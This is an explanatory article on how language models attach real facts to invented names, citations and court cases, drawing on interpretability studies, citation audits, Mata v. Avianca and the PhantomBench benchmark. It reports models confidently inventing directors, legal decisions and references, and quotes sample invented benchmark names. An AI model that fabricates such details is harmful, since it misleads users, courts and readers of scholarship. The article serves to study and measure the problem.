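# How language models attach real facts to things that do not exist

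## What the error is, and how a language model handles a name

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When a user asks about something that does not exist, such as a made-up film, the model may reply that it has no record of it or may answer anyway. Some of those answers consist of true facts about something else. Researchers usually classify them as hallucination, which *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes as plausible but nonfactual content.

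Suppose a user asks who directed the film "20 Angry Men", and the model names Sidney Lumet. There is no such film, but Lumet did direct "12 Angry Men" (1957). This exchange is hypothetical, but the pair of titles comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of which names a model recognises.

An entity is a single named thing, such as a person, film, paper or company, and an attribute is a fact about it, such as a film's director. An invented entity is a named thing that neither exists nor belongs to established fiction, such as "20 Angry Men". A spliced attribute belongs to one particular real entity, the donor, but a model assigns it to an invented entity. In the illustration, the donor is "12 Angry Men".

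### Neighbouring errors

A splice is easily confused with a typical guess, which is an answer that fits the kind of thing asked about but doesn't come from a particular entity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", which it completed with "pickleball". They interpret this as the model having no information about Batkin and picking a plausible sport more or less at random. Many people play pickleball, so the answer doesn't indicate a particular donor. A release year of 1987 for "20 Angry Men" would also be a typical guess.

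Models also state wrong facts about real people. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which other people wrote. The model may have arrived at this famous paper in the right field in much the same way as it got from "20 Angry Men" to Lumet. But Karpathy has written papers, so the model could have given a true answer. When asked who directed "20 Angry Men", the only correct reply is to point out that it has no director.

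A language model can also merge two real people who share a name. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked Llama-2-13b-chat for a biography of Dick Hanley and got a man born in 1936 who died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the death to a figure in American football. The biography scored 100% on a metric that checks each fact separately against Wikipedia. Similar mixing led to a lawsuit, Battle v. Microsoft, in July 2023. According to the law firm BCLP, the complaint alleges that Microsoft's search engine Bing conflated Jeffery Battle, an Air Force veteran and adjunct professor, with Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. Unlike a splice, both cases involve two real people who share a name, apart from a small spelling difference in the Battle case. Hanley's biography also differs from a splice because Chiang and Lee had put Wikipedia passages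 in the prompt and told the model to use nothing else, so the model mixed up material it had been given. "Sidney Lumet" would have to come from factual recall, meaning what the model stored in its weights (its adjustable internal numbers) during training.

Fiction needs separate treatment. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) sorts entities into real, known fiction and invented. This distinction is useful because a model can describe an established character correctly, as when it says that Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street. And a user who requests an imaginary cast and crew for "20 Angry Men" has asked the model to make them up, so a reply that includes Lumet makes no false claim.

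Published classifications of hallucination fit the splice poorly. Huang and colleagues divide factual errors into contradictions of real-world facts, such as crediting Edison with the telephone, and fabrications that nobody can verify. "Sidney Lumet" contradicts no fact about who directed "20 Angry Men", because the film doesn't exist, but anyone can trace where the name came from. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates fabricated entities, which the model introduces, from fictional attributions, or made-up claims about real entities. Here the user introduced the entity, and the answer is a fictional attribution only if we read it as a claim about Lumet. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes a "conflation of facts" that could include a splice, but it also includes merged biographies and blended events. The term "amalgamated" hallucinations, used in *A comprehensive taxonomy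 of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025), sounds closer to a splice than it is, because it covers facts or conditions that all appear in one prompt.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) instead sorts errors by what the model has in memory. In a confabulation, the memory is absent, while in a "semantic illusion," the model errs even though it can answer an equivalent question correctly. A splice resembles both, because the model has no facts about the invented film to remember but may remember the donor's director.

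### What would prove a splice

An answer of "Sidney Lumet" only suggests a splice. To establish one, a researcher has to show that the name is invented, that the attribute belongs to one identifiable donor, and that suppressing the model's internal representation of the donor changes the answer.

Showing that a name is invented requires searching a great deal of text. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, made candidate names by recombining pieces of real ones, such as "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any with an exact match, under four styles of capitalisation, in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. This left 62,411 terms and names. Other studies use names that are obscure rather than invented. Ferrando and colleagues drew players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and labelled an entity unknown if the model got all its attributes wrong. Typing errors can also make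 a real name look invented. Someone who asks about "20 Angry Men" may mean the real film "12 Angry Men", so a model that finds no film with the first title but adds that Lumet directed the second has attached the fact to the correct film.

Identifying a donor requires a distinctive attribute. Lumet directed dozens of films, so his name alone does not identify one. The near-identical title makes "12 Angry Men" the likely donor, and an answer that also gave 1957 as the year and Henry Fonda as the star would make this almost certain. It would also help to know how often the model names Lumet for invented films with quite different titles, since a famous director may just be a common guess.

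Many studies establish only that the name is invented, because they set out to measure whether models answer at all. Jung and Gonen's hallucination rate is the share of queries on which the model neither declines to answer nor says that the thing is unknown or does not exist. *HalluLens* (2025) reports a false acceptance rate, based on whether a reply treats the non-existent thing as existing. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), the automatic judge is instructed to count any specific value as a hallucination, hedged or not, "even if it might accidentally be correct". All of these measures score "Sidney Lumet", a real director, the same as a made-up director's name. The resulting rates therefore give only an upper limit on how common splices were in each test.

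### From a name to an answer

Suppressing a donor requires access to the inside of the model, and so some acquaintance with its parts.

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. "20 Angry Men" and "12 Angry Men" share all their tokens except those for the number, so the model starts with similar input for both titles.

For each token, the model keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it revises in a series of steps called layers. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 28 layers. In the first layer, the hidden state for "Men" reflects little beyond the word itself. Some layers later, it may reflect the whole title, and perhaps facts about the film.

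Two kinds of component revise the hidden state. Attention heads move information between token positions. For example, one head might carry "12" and "Angry" forward to "Men", so that the last token represents the whole title. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, work on each position separately. Each of their neurons detects a pattern in the hidden state and adds something to it in response. A neuron that responds to "12 Angry Men" could add information that leads to Lumet.

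*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) summarises the usual account of factual recall, in which the last token of a name accumulates attributes from the model's weights. The last token of the prompt, where the answer will begin, then picks out the attribute needed to answer the question. A splice could arise if "20 Angry Men" accumulated the attributes of "12 Angry Men".

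*Contrastive Projection* (2026) compared hidden states for real and invented names in the small model Phi-2 and converted the differences into the words they favour. Real names brought up associated facts, such as alternating current for Tesla and radioactivity for Curie. Invented names such as Halvard Kessler brought up pieces of the name and junk, which looks more like the start of a typical guess than of a splice. However, Halvard Kessler is not one word away from a famous name, so the result may not carry over to invented titles that are one word away from a famous title.

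### Why a model answers at all

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text only to predict the next token. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) points out that a model trained this way always has to supply a guess. The result is a base model, which Huang and colleagues call a completion machine. Given "The director of 20 Angry Men is", it continues with a name, because sentences of that form continue with names. Whether the film exists makes little difference to which continuation is likely.

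Further training turns the base model into a chat model. Developers show it instructions paired with good responses, then adjust it according to human preferences between responses. Some of the examples teach it to decline when it lacks the facts, a practice that Ferrando and colleagues note is described in the technical reports for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The effect is visible in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed the bare sentence about Michael Batkin with "pickleball". When a user put the question in chat format, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure.

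Abstention is thus a trained habit added to an older habit of completion. It can fail, partly through internal features that mark names as known or unknown, but this failure does not by itself produce a splice. When Anthropic's researchers artificially switched on the features for a known answer, the chat model replied that Batkin plays chess, which is another typical guess with no apparent donor.

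### Tools for looking inside

Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret, so researchers often work with features instead. A feature is a direction in the hidden state that represents something recognisable, such as "courtroom drama" or "a known name". The hidden state at "Men" is roughly a sum of a few features at different strengths.

Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then reconstructs the hidden state from that list. Its training penalises reconstruction errors and the number of nonzero entries. Running it on both film titles would show which features both titles activate and which only one does.

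A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's hidden states, such as whether the title just mentioned is real. If the probe succeeds, the hidden states contain that information, but the model may not use it. Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen invented title as more likely to be invented than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means the probe separates the two groups perfectly.

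To find out which information the model uses, researchers have to change its hidden state and see how the output changes. In steering, they add or subtract a feature while the model runs. If *x* is the hidden state and *d* is the feature's direction, the new state is *x* + α*d*, where α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the feature. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated those for California, the answer became "Sacramento". For the film question, one could suppress whatever features stand for "12 Angry Men" and check whether the model still answers "Lumet".

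Activation patching does not require identifying features. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the other at a chosen token and layer, and checks whether the second answer changes to match the first. For example, the researcher could copy the state at "Men" from the question about "20 Angry Men" into a question about an unrelated invented film. If the model then named Lumet, that state carried the answer.

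Work on real names suggests how donor suppression might work in practice. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for "entity cells", MLP neurons each tied to a single entity. They fed the model prompts about 200 popular entities, such as "The origin of Donald Trump", and chose for each entity the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the end of the name. Then they multiplied that neuron's activity by a negative number. When they set the Obama neuron to minus three times its normal activity, a normalised score for recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. In Qwen2.5-7B, 131 of the 200 neurons had a similarly selective effect.

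The reverse experiment also worked, though less completely. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X" and activated the neuron matching that name. On questions the model could already answer, a correct answer appared among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" also led to the same neuron as the correct spelling. This is useful for misspellings, but a made-up title that closely resembles a real one could conceivably lead to the real one's neuron in the same way.

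To apply the method to the film, a researcher would look for a neuron for "12 Angry Men" and confirm that suppressing it removes the correct answer about that film and spares other films. The researcher would then ask about "20 Angry Men" with the neuron suppressed. If the model stopped answering "Lumet", the answer had depended on the donor. Getting "Lumet" again would show much less, because the single-neuron effects were clearest in Qwen2.5-7B and weaker in the other models that Yona and colleagues tried. The donor's fact could also still reach the answer by another path if recall is as redundant and distributed as *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* claims.

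## Fabricated references and court citations built from real details

Citations show the clearest traces of splicing in everyday use. It is hard to tell where a model got the birthplace in a made-up biography, but a scholarly reference consists of separate fields: authors, title, journal or conference, year, pages and often a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article. A reader can look up each field in databases, see which ones are right, and sometimes find the other work that a wrong one matches.

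Some false references attribute a nonexistent work to real people, and these may be splices. Attributing a real work to the wrong people is an ordinary factual error.

### References taken apart

For *Testing Our Foundations* (2027), Denny, Barbre and colleagues searched the reference lists of computing-education papers. One entry credits David Weintrop, Shriram Krishnamurthi and Armando Fox with "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be", a 2023 conference paper. The title, conference and DOI belong to a real paper. The three named authors are prominent in the field, but they did not write it and published nothing together that year. Denny and two of his fellow auditors helped write the real paper. Claude 3.5 Haiku made a similar mistake when it credited Andrej Karpathy with another team's paper.

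Sometimes a citation that names the wrong authors also takes other details from their work. The AI-detection company GPTZero checked papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and listed 100 false citations with notes on each. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, describes one that has Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba presenting "DeepFM", a method for predicting clicks, at a 2015 conference. DeepFM is a real paper by other people. The authors, year and conference all match the paper in which Kingma and Ba introduced Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks. Because DeepFM exists, this citation is still not a splice in the strict sense.

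A closer example on GPTZero's list attributes "A benchmark model for power system stability controls" (2020) to Mario Paolone and eight co-authors. The nine names match a real paper from 2020, but the title, journal, volume and page numbers do not. Nine names together are far more distinctive than the name of a single film director, so there is little doubt that they came from that paper.

Even so, the model may have produced the Paolone entry in the opposite order from the "20 Angry Men" example, where the invented title comes first and the borrowed fact follows. A reference usually begins with its authors, and a language model writes from left to right. If the model wrote the entry in that order, the nine names came before the title, and the model may have recalled a real author list and then made up a paper to go with it. A finished reference doesn't show whether the model started from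 the names or the title.

In other cases the details are real but don't come from a single work. In the *Nature* feature *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine an AI-generated reference to "Single-session interventions for mental health", by Schleider, Abel and Weisz, in the 2022 volume of the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, and the other two have published with Schleider. Some of their real titles share words with the invented one. The volume number is plausible for 2022, and the DOI begins like others from that journal, though it leads nowhere. These details all point to one small area of psychology but not to a specific source, and the reference looks like a typical guess by a model with detailed knowledge of that area.

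An identifier in a fabricated reference may lead to a real paper, but that doesn't mean the model took anything from that paper. GPTZero's list includes an article on the gender wage gap credited to the economist Claudia Goldin. The title matches none of Goldin's works, and the journal, volume and page numbers lead to an unrelated article. Articles fill most of a journal's pages, so almost any plausible page number falls inside one. Preprint servers number their papers in sequence, so almost any plausible preprint number also leads to a real paper.

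### A court decision and a reading list

The best-known legal example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued the airline in New York over an injury from a serving cart. In March 2023, the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel examined several of these decisions in a sanctions opinion that June.

One was "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly a 2019 decision of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Atlanta. The text that the lawyers gave the court named three real judges. Robin Rosenbaum and the supposed author, Adalberto Jordan, sit on the Eleventh Circuit, but Patrick Higginbotham is a Fifth Circuit judge. The docket number, 18-13694, belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*. The citation, 925 F.3d 1339, refers to page 1339 of volume 925 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, which is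 part of *J.D. v. Azar*, a different appeals court's decision about abortion access for migrant minors in government custody.

Neither case is a convincing source for the details. Courts number their dockets in sequence and the *Federal Reporter* prints decisions one after another, so most plausible numbers belong to a real case. A dispute about an airline also has little in common with *J.D. v. Azar*. Two of the three judges would be reasonable guesses for any Eleventh Circuit case.

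The fake decision cites "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines", 516 F.3d 1237, as an Eleventh Circuit case from 2008. The US Supreme Court decided a real case of that name in 1996, which appears in volume 516 of a different series, the *United States Reports*. The fake citation keeps the real case's name and volume number but changes the court, year, series and page. It is a garbled reference to a real decision rather than a splice, but the shared volume number is unlikely to be a coincidence.

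*Mata* is also unusual because the court record includes prompts. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who used ChatGPT, asked it to argue that an airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing, then asked for supporting cases, which it made up. When the court ordered copies of the decisions, Schwartz asked ChatGPT for their text. This time he was asking about an invented decision by name, as in the film example, and ChatGPT supplied a panel of judges, a docket number and a story that starts as a wrongful-death claim and turns into a different man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

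Such filings have become common. By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions about them. In April 2026 the *New York Times* reported that a leading law firm had said AI hallucinations caused errors in a court filing. The database includes only cases where someone noticed the error and a court addressed it. Its total is also a poor measure of splicing, because it includes false quotations and misdescribed real cases along with invented ones.

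In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* printed a summer reading list of fifteen books, ten of which were invented but credited to real novelists. The list attributed "Tidewater Dreams" to Isabel Allende and "The Last Algorithm" to Andy Weir. The freelance writer who compiled it admitted using AI. Weir writes science-driven thrillers, and the list described "The Last Algorithm" as another one, so the invented book seems tailored to him. As with the Paolone reference, the model may have started from the person and invented the work.

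### How the audits count blended references

Individual cases show that blends happen. Audits of reference lists might show how often, but auditors disagree about what to count.

Denny and colleagues did the most detailed checking by hand. They collected 113,588 references from computing-education papers published since 2021 and compared them with the digital library of the ACM, the main professional society for computing. They found 464 suspicious entries, in which either the listed authors did not match a known paper or no paper had that title. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches found no valid record and some of its information was provably false. Thirty references met that standard, spread over 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. Thirteen appeared to be wholly invented. The other 17 gave the titles of real works with at least some false author names, though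 seven of those also listed at least one correct author.

The same audit shows how easily human and technical errors can be mistaken for hallucinations. It examined 828 references whose listed authors seemed not to match the real ones. The most common explanation, found in 229 cases, was that the printed reference was correct but the database record was faulty. Most of the 225 real errors in author lists involved missing names. One reference to a brain-imaging study omitted two of the six authors from the middle of the list, a mistake a tired person could make as easily as a model.

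GPTZero scanned 4,841 NeurIPS papers and published 100 citations, from 53 of the papers, with errors it considers typical of AI and rare in human writing. Its criteria explicitly include combining details from several real sources. The company says its tool catches 99 of 100 flawed citations. In *CiteAudit*, a benchmark for citation checkers, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the tool identified 338 of 467 false references from real manuscripts, or 72%. Under their strict definition, a mismatch in any main field can make a reference fake.

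In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) sorted GPTZero's 100 citations into five categories. Total fabrications made up 66%, and 27% were cases of "partial attribute corruption", which blend real and false details. Another 4% had identifiers that led to the wrong paper, 2% contained unfilled placeholders such as "Firstname Lastname", and 1% had a plausible but nonexistent title. Ansari concludes that language models tend to invent references rather than retrieve and corrupt real ones.

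The 66% figure cannot support that conclusion. Ansari defines a total fabrication as having no overlap with any real scholarly work, yet the main example, by "John Smith and Jane Doe", names a real journal. Another supposed total fabrication is "Mineclip", by Mehdi Azabou and others. GPTZero found no match for its title or authors, but the researchers who cited it later told GPTZero that they had meant "Mine your own view", a real 2021 paper whose first author is Azabou. The citation had kept part of the title and one author, but neither GPTZero's check nor Ansari's coding identified the source. Ansari, the only coder, worked from GPTZero's notes, and some other total fabrications may also have real sources that nobody has identified. The 27% is better read as a minimum for blends in this set.

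Larger audits rely on matching titles, so they miss some blends. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three conferences on language technology. They selected citations that mentioned these conferences or preprints and searched for each title in databases. If no known title was at least 90% similar, character by character, they checked the citation by hand. They then counted it as false if they found no such work, or if they found a similar one but at least two main details were wrong. They found 295 papers with a false reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. This search would normally have missed the Weintrop reference because its title is real. Sakai and colleagues stopped checking a paper once they had found one false reference, so they counted affected papers, not references.

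Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, analysed 111 million references from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the biomedical archive PubMed Central. They also looked only for nonexistent titles. Some titles failed to match even before ChatGPT, because of formatting slips and gaps in databases, so they counted only the increase over that earlier rate as hallucination. They estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. In August the rate ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv to 1.91% on SSRN. Subtracting the earlier rate removes ordinary human error from the total, but it can't show whether a particular reference came from a model.

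"Fabricated citations: an audit across 2.5 million biomedical papers", by Maxim Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, tested individual references instead. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the team checked 97.1 million references with an identifier, from papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if its details did not match the identifier and no database contained the cited work. If the work was real but the identifier was wrong, they recorded a "reference error". They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

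Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, about twice what the *Lancet* team found there in more than three years. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in method. The *Lancet* audit leaves out references without an identifier, which a made-up reference may well lack, and counts only those that failed every check. Zhao and colleagues instead extrapolate from a 10% sample of papers.

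| Audit | Nonexistent work, real authors | Real work, wrong authors |
|---|---|---|
| Denny and colleagues | Counted | Counted |
| Shmatko and colleagues (GPTZero) | Counted | Counted |
| Sakai and colleagues | Counted | Usually missed, since the title matches |
| Zhao and colleagues | Counted | Not counted |
| Topaz and colleagues (*The Lancet*) | Counted if the reference has an identifier | Not counted as fabricated |

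All of these totals lump fabrications built from real details together with other inventions. An invented title credited to John Smith counts the same as one credited to nine real co-authors.

### Whose names the false references use

Zhao and colleagues found that the names on the nonexistent works were 22.2% less likely to match any researcher's profile than names on real references from the same month and field, so many were probably invented too. The names that did match belonged disproportionately to prominent researchers, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than researchers named on comparable real references. To reduce mistaken matches between people with the same name, the team accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's own work.

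This pattern fits typical guessing at least as well as splicing. A model that often sees a name beside a topic might attach that name to any invented paper on the topic. The invented author lists also tend to be shorter than real ones, and they follow the custom of placing a senior researcher last less consistently. If models usually copied whole author lists from a donor, as in the Paolone case, the lists should still follow that custom. The real references in papers with hallucinated references also favour prominent authors, so the preference is not specific to invented works.

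At the other extreme, some false citations use names that belong to nobody in particular. John Smith or J. Smith appears in false citations from three NeurIPS papers on GPTZero's list, and a fourth paper credits "WebVoyager", a real paper, to John Doe and Jane Smith. These are stock placeholder names, so their recurrence doesn't suggest that the references have a common source.

Agreement between models is good evidence that a cited work exists, but models sometimes give the same false reference. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) collected 69,557 citations from ten commercial models and reports that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% for citations on which at least three models agreed.

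### Copying, editing and the missing prompt

Once a false reference is in print, people and machines can copy it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries in Google Scholar that exist only because other papers cite them. Their audit treats a title as valid if Google Scholar shows that several papers cite it consistently, so it would not count a fabricated title as false if the title had spread widely enough.

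Copying also makes it harder to find where a false reference came from. Ansari traced one NeurIPS citation, "Neuralrgb-d", to an earlier preprint with the same false reference and suggested that a model had learned it from contaminated training data. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper share a subject and the name "NFL-BA", so they look like two versions of one project, and the researchers may have reused their own bibliography. Sakai and colleagues warn that authors can also pick up false entries from Google Scholar or reference managers without using a language model themselves.

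Even when a model did produce the error, the prompt is usually missing, and it could change how the error should be interpreted. In a statement to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, the NeurIPS board suggested that authors may have given a model a partial description of a paper and asked only for a formatted reference. The real names or title words might then have come from the user, not the model's memory.

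In a case described in the *Nature* feature, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found that a dental journal had cited a *Nature* paper under his name that he didn't recognise. The title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021, but the DOI did not lead there. A co-author of the dental paper said that the team had used ChatGPT to find references and that this one was a corrupted suggestion. The journal then corrected it to cite the preprint. Without the co-author's explanation, an auditor might have recorded the reference as a nonexistent *Nature* article with a real author, and so as a possible splice. Given the correction, it counts as a distorted reference to a real work.

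People also remove many errors before references are published. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found that by August 2025 these manuscripts had a hallucination rate of 2.2%, about 4.5 times that of accepted ones. Grounded AI, a company that checks citations for publishers, told Naddaf and Quill that it flags about ten times as many possible problems in submissions as in publications. Obvious inventions may be easier to catch than blends with familiar names. If so, blends would make up a larger share of the fabricated references that get published than of those that models write.

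### A test with known models and prompts

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, removed some of this uncertainty by generating the references themselves. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 real papers, plus the second author if there were only two. The models could search the web and had to return each reference in BibTeX, a standard format with labelled fields. Rao and Callison-Burch then compared up to nine fields in each reference with the true record.

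Their scoring separates two errors that the audits merge. A field is "fabricated" if its value has no identifiable source and "substituted" if the value comes from a real but wrong source, such as another paper. Of 23,103 fields, 83.6% were correct, 10.1% were missing, 1.8% were fabricated, and 1.0% were substituted. Most of the rest were partly right. In this test, substituted values were about half as common as fabricated ones, even though they include details from the wrong version of the right paper. The split is approximate because another model assigned the labels, and a human checker agreed with it on about 80% of a sample.

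When the author, year or type of publication was wrong, the venue and DOI were usually wrong too, which suggests that the model had sometimes described a different paper. The Kingma and Ba reference looks like a partial case of this, with only the title left from the intended paper. Other entries had a single wrong field, often a page number.

Accuracy fell from 92.7% of fields for highly cited older papers to 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that models rely on memory even when they can search. But a substituted field could come from either memory or search, since a search might also return the wrong paper. All 931 papers exist, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would fill in the fields of a made-up paper.

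## What models say when asked about invented things

Jung and Gonen used PhantomBench's 62,411 invented names to measure how often models supply details about things that don't exist. They asked six open models about all the names and 17 other models about smaller samples.

### How PhantomBench invents a name

Jung and Gonen started from 17 collections of real names, including medical terms, festivals, elections, accidents and historical events. They left out names of people, so the results may not apply to invented biographies.

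Each invented technical term is a real one with half of its words replaced. "Nuclear chemistry", for example, became "entermolecule chemistry", whose first word blends "enteric" and "macromolecule". Each invented entity combines a common pattern, such as "Battle for", with a rarer word or phrase from the same category, such as "Wagner". The resulting names include "Dock Hill miners' strike" and "Melbourne Screams Short Film Festival".

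This produced 109,573 candidates. The researchers searched for them in Dolma, a public corpus of 2.6 trillion tokens from web pages, books, academic papers and other sources. They discarded the 31,001 candidates that appeared there word for word, then removed some of the names that followed overused patterns. Because some names of real things may have remained, they ran two more checks on a sample of 2,260 names. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash, with access to Google Search, judged that 104 of them referred to real things. Another 156 names, possibly overlapping with these, had a close variant in the corpus, such as "vibration coefficients" for "vibratory coefficients". Leaving out either group changed no hallucination rate by more than 1.7 percentage points.

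An exact-match search can't show how close an invented name is to a real one. "Battle for Wagner" passed the search, but the Battle of Fort Wagner was a real Union attack in South Carolina in 1863. If a model gave that place and year for "Battle for Wagner", it might have attached a real battle's facts to an invented one, or it might have taken the question as a loosely worded reference to the real battle. Under PhantomBench's rules, the reply would count as a hallucination unless the model made clear which battle it meant.

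Many of the other names have no such obvious neighbour, and some, such as "Conference on Technology Asia-Pacific Digital", hardly look like names. Two raters found the invented entities about as plausible as rare real ones but less specific, with an average specificity score of 2.64 out of 5, compared with 3.62 for the real ones.

### What counts as answering

Jung and Gonen asked four kinds of question about each name: whether the thing exists, what it is or means, when it happened or first appeared, and where. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether each reply was an abstention, which meant expressing enough uncertainty, pointing out a problem with the question, asking for context or openly answering a different question. All other replies counted as hallucinations.

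To check the judge, four people labelled 120 replies. Jung and Gonen then left out one person at a time and compared how well that person and the judge each agreed with the other three. The judge passed all four comparisons. However, the test gives an automatic judge some leeway because it costs less than a person, so a judge can pass and still make mistakes.

### Questions that take existence for granted

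Averaged over the six models, 16.2% of replies to existence questions and 33.4% of replies to questions about meaning treated the invented thing as real. Averaging Jung and Gonen's results in the same way gives about 22% for questions about dates and 29% for questions about places. Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to make things up when the user's question presupposes that the thing exists. For example, "Where did the Dock Hill miners' strike take place?" assumes that there was a strike, unlike "Is the Dock Hill miners' strike a real event?"

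The table shows hallucination rates on a sample of 1,200 invented entities for some of the models.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0% | 23.9% | 16.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.5% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 8.0% | 23.5% | 33.4% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 86.0% | 77.3% | 85.2% |
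| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.7% | 61.5% | 56.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8.7% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.0% | 30.8% | 14.3% | 27.7% |

The effect is largest in GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before answering. It treated 4.7% of the entities as real when asked whether they existed, but gave a location for most of them when asked where they were. But Llama 3.1 8B wrongly accepted more entities when asked whether they existed than when asked for a date or place, so presupposition can't be the only influence.

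The type of fact requested also matters. On technical terms, Jung and Gonen found higher rates for questions about a term's etymology, uses or related concepts than for questions about dates and places. They suggest that the more open questions allow a wider range of plausible answers. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* tested four models on 3,000 invented subjects and found that they answered more often when the relation was more linear, roughly meaning that one fixed formula can turn the hidden state for any subject into its attribute. The partial correlation stayed at about 0.68 after controls for the length of the names and prompts, and stayed positive after controls for how real the names looked.

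People also accept false presuppositions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* mentions a well-known psychology question, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" Many people answer "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's. They accept a fact about one figure as true of a similar one, much as a model does in a splice.

Semantic illusions in language models are comparable errors, and the paper has a test that separates them from confabulations. Researchers reword a question the model got wrong, without adding hints, and vary the instructions and the randomness of the output. The error is a semantic illusion if any version gets the right answer, and a confabulation if every version gets a confident wrong answer. If the model never answers correctly but sometimes expresses uncertainty, the paper doesn't count the error as a hallucination. About ten rewordings were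 enough for stable labels.

GPT-OSS's errors look like semantic illusions, since the model usually didn't accept that the same things existed when asked directly. But "Does it exist?" is not a rewording of "Where was it?", so PhantomBench doesn't test whether rewording a question changes the answer. Using that test on invented things would also require deciding what counts as a right answer. A model might sometimes say "I have no record of that strike" and sometimes name a town. If the first reply counts as correct, the model has a semantic illusion, but if it counts only as uncertainty, the model has not hallucinated.

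### Which models answered most often

Across all four question types, the hallucination rate was 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

A model can have a low rate because it is reluctant to answer questions in general. Jung and Gonen found that the models with the lowest rates also tended to abstain more often when asked about common real concepts. *HalluLens* had found the same thing in Llama 3.1 8B, which declined 83.1% of answerable questions written from Wikipedia pages, while OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 4.1%.

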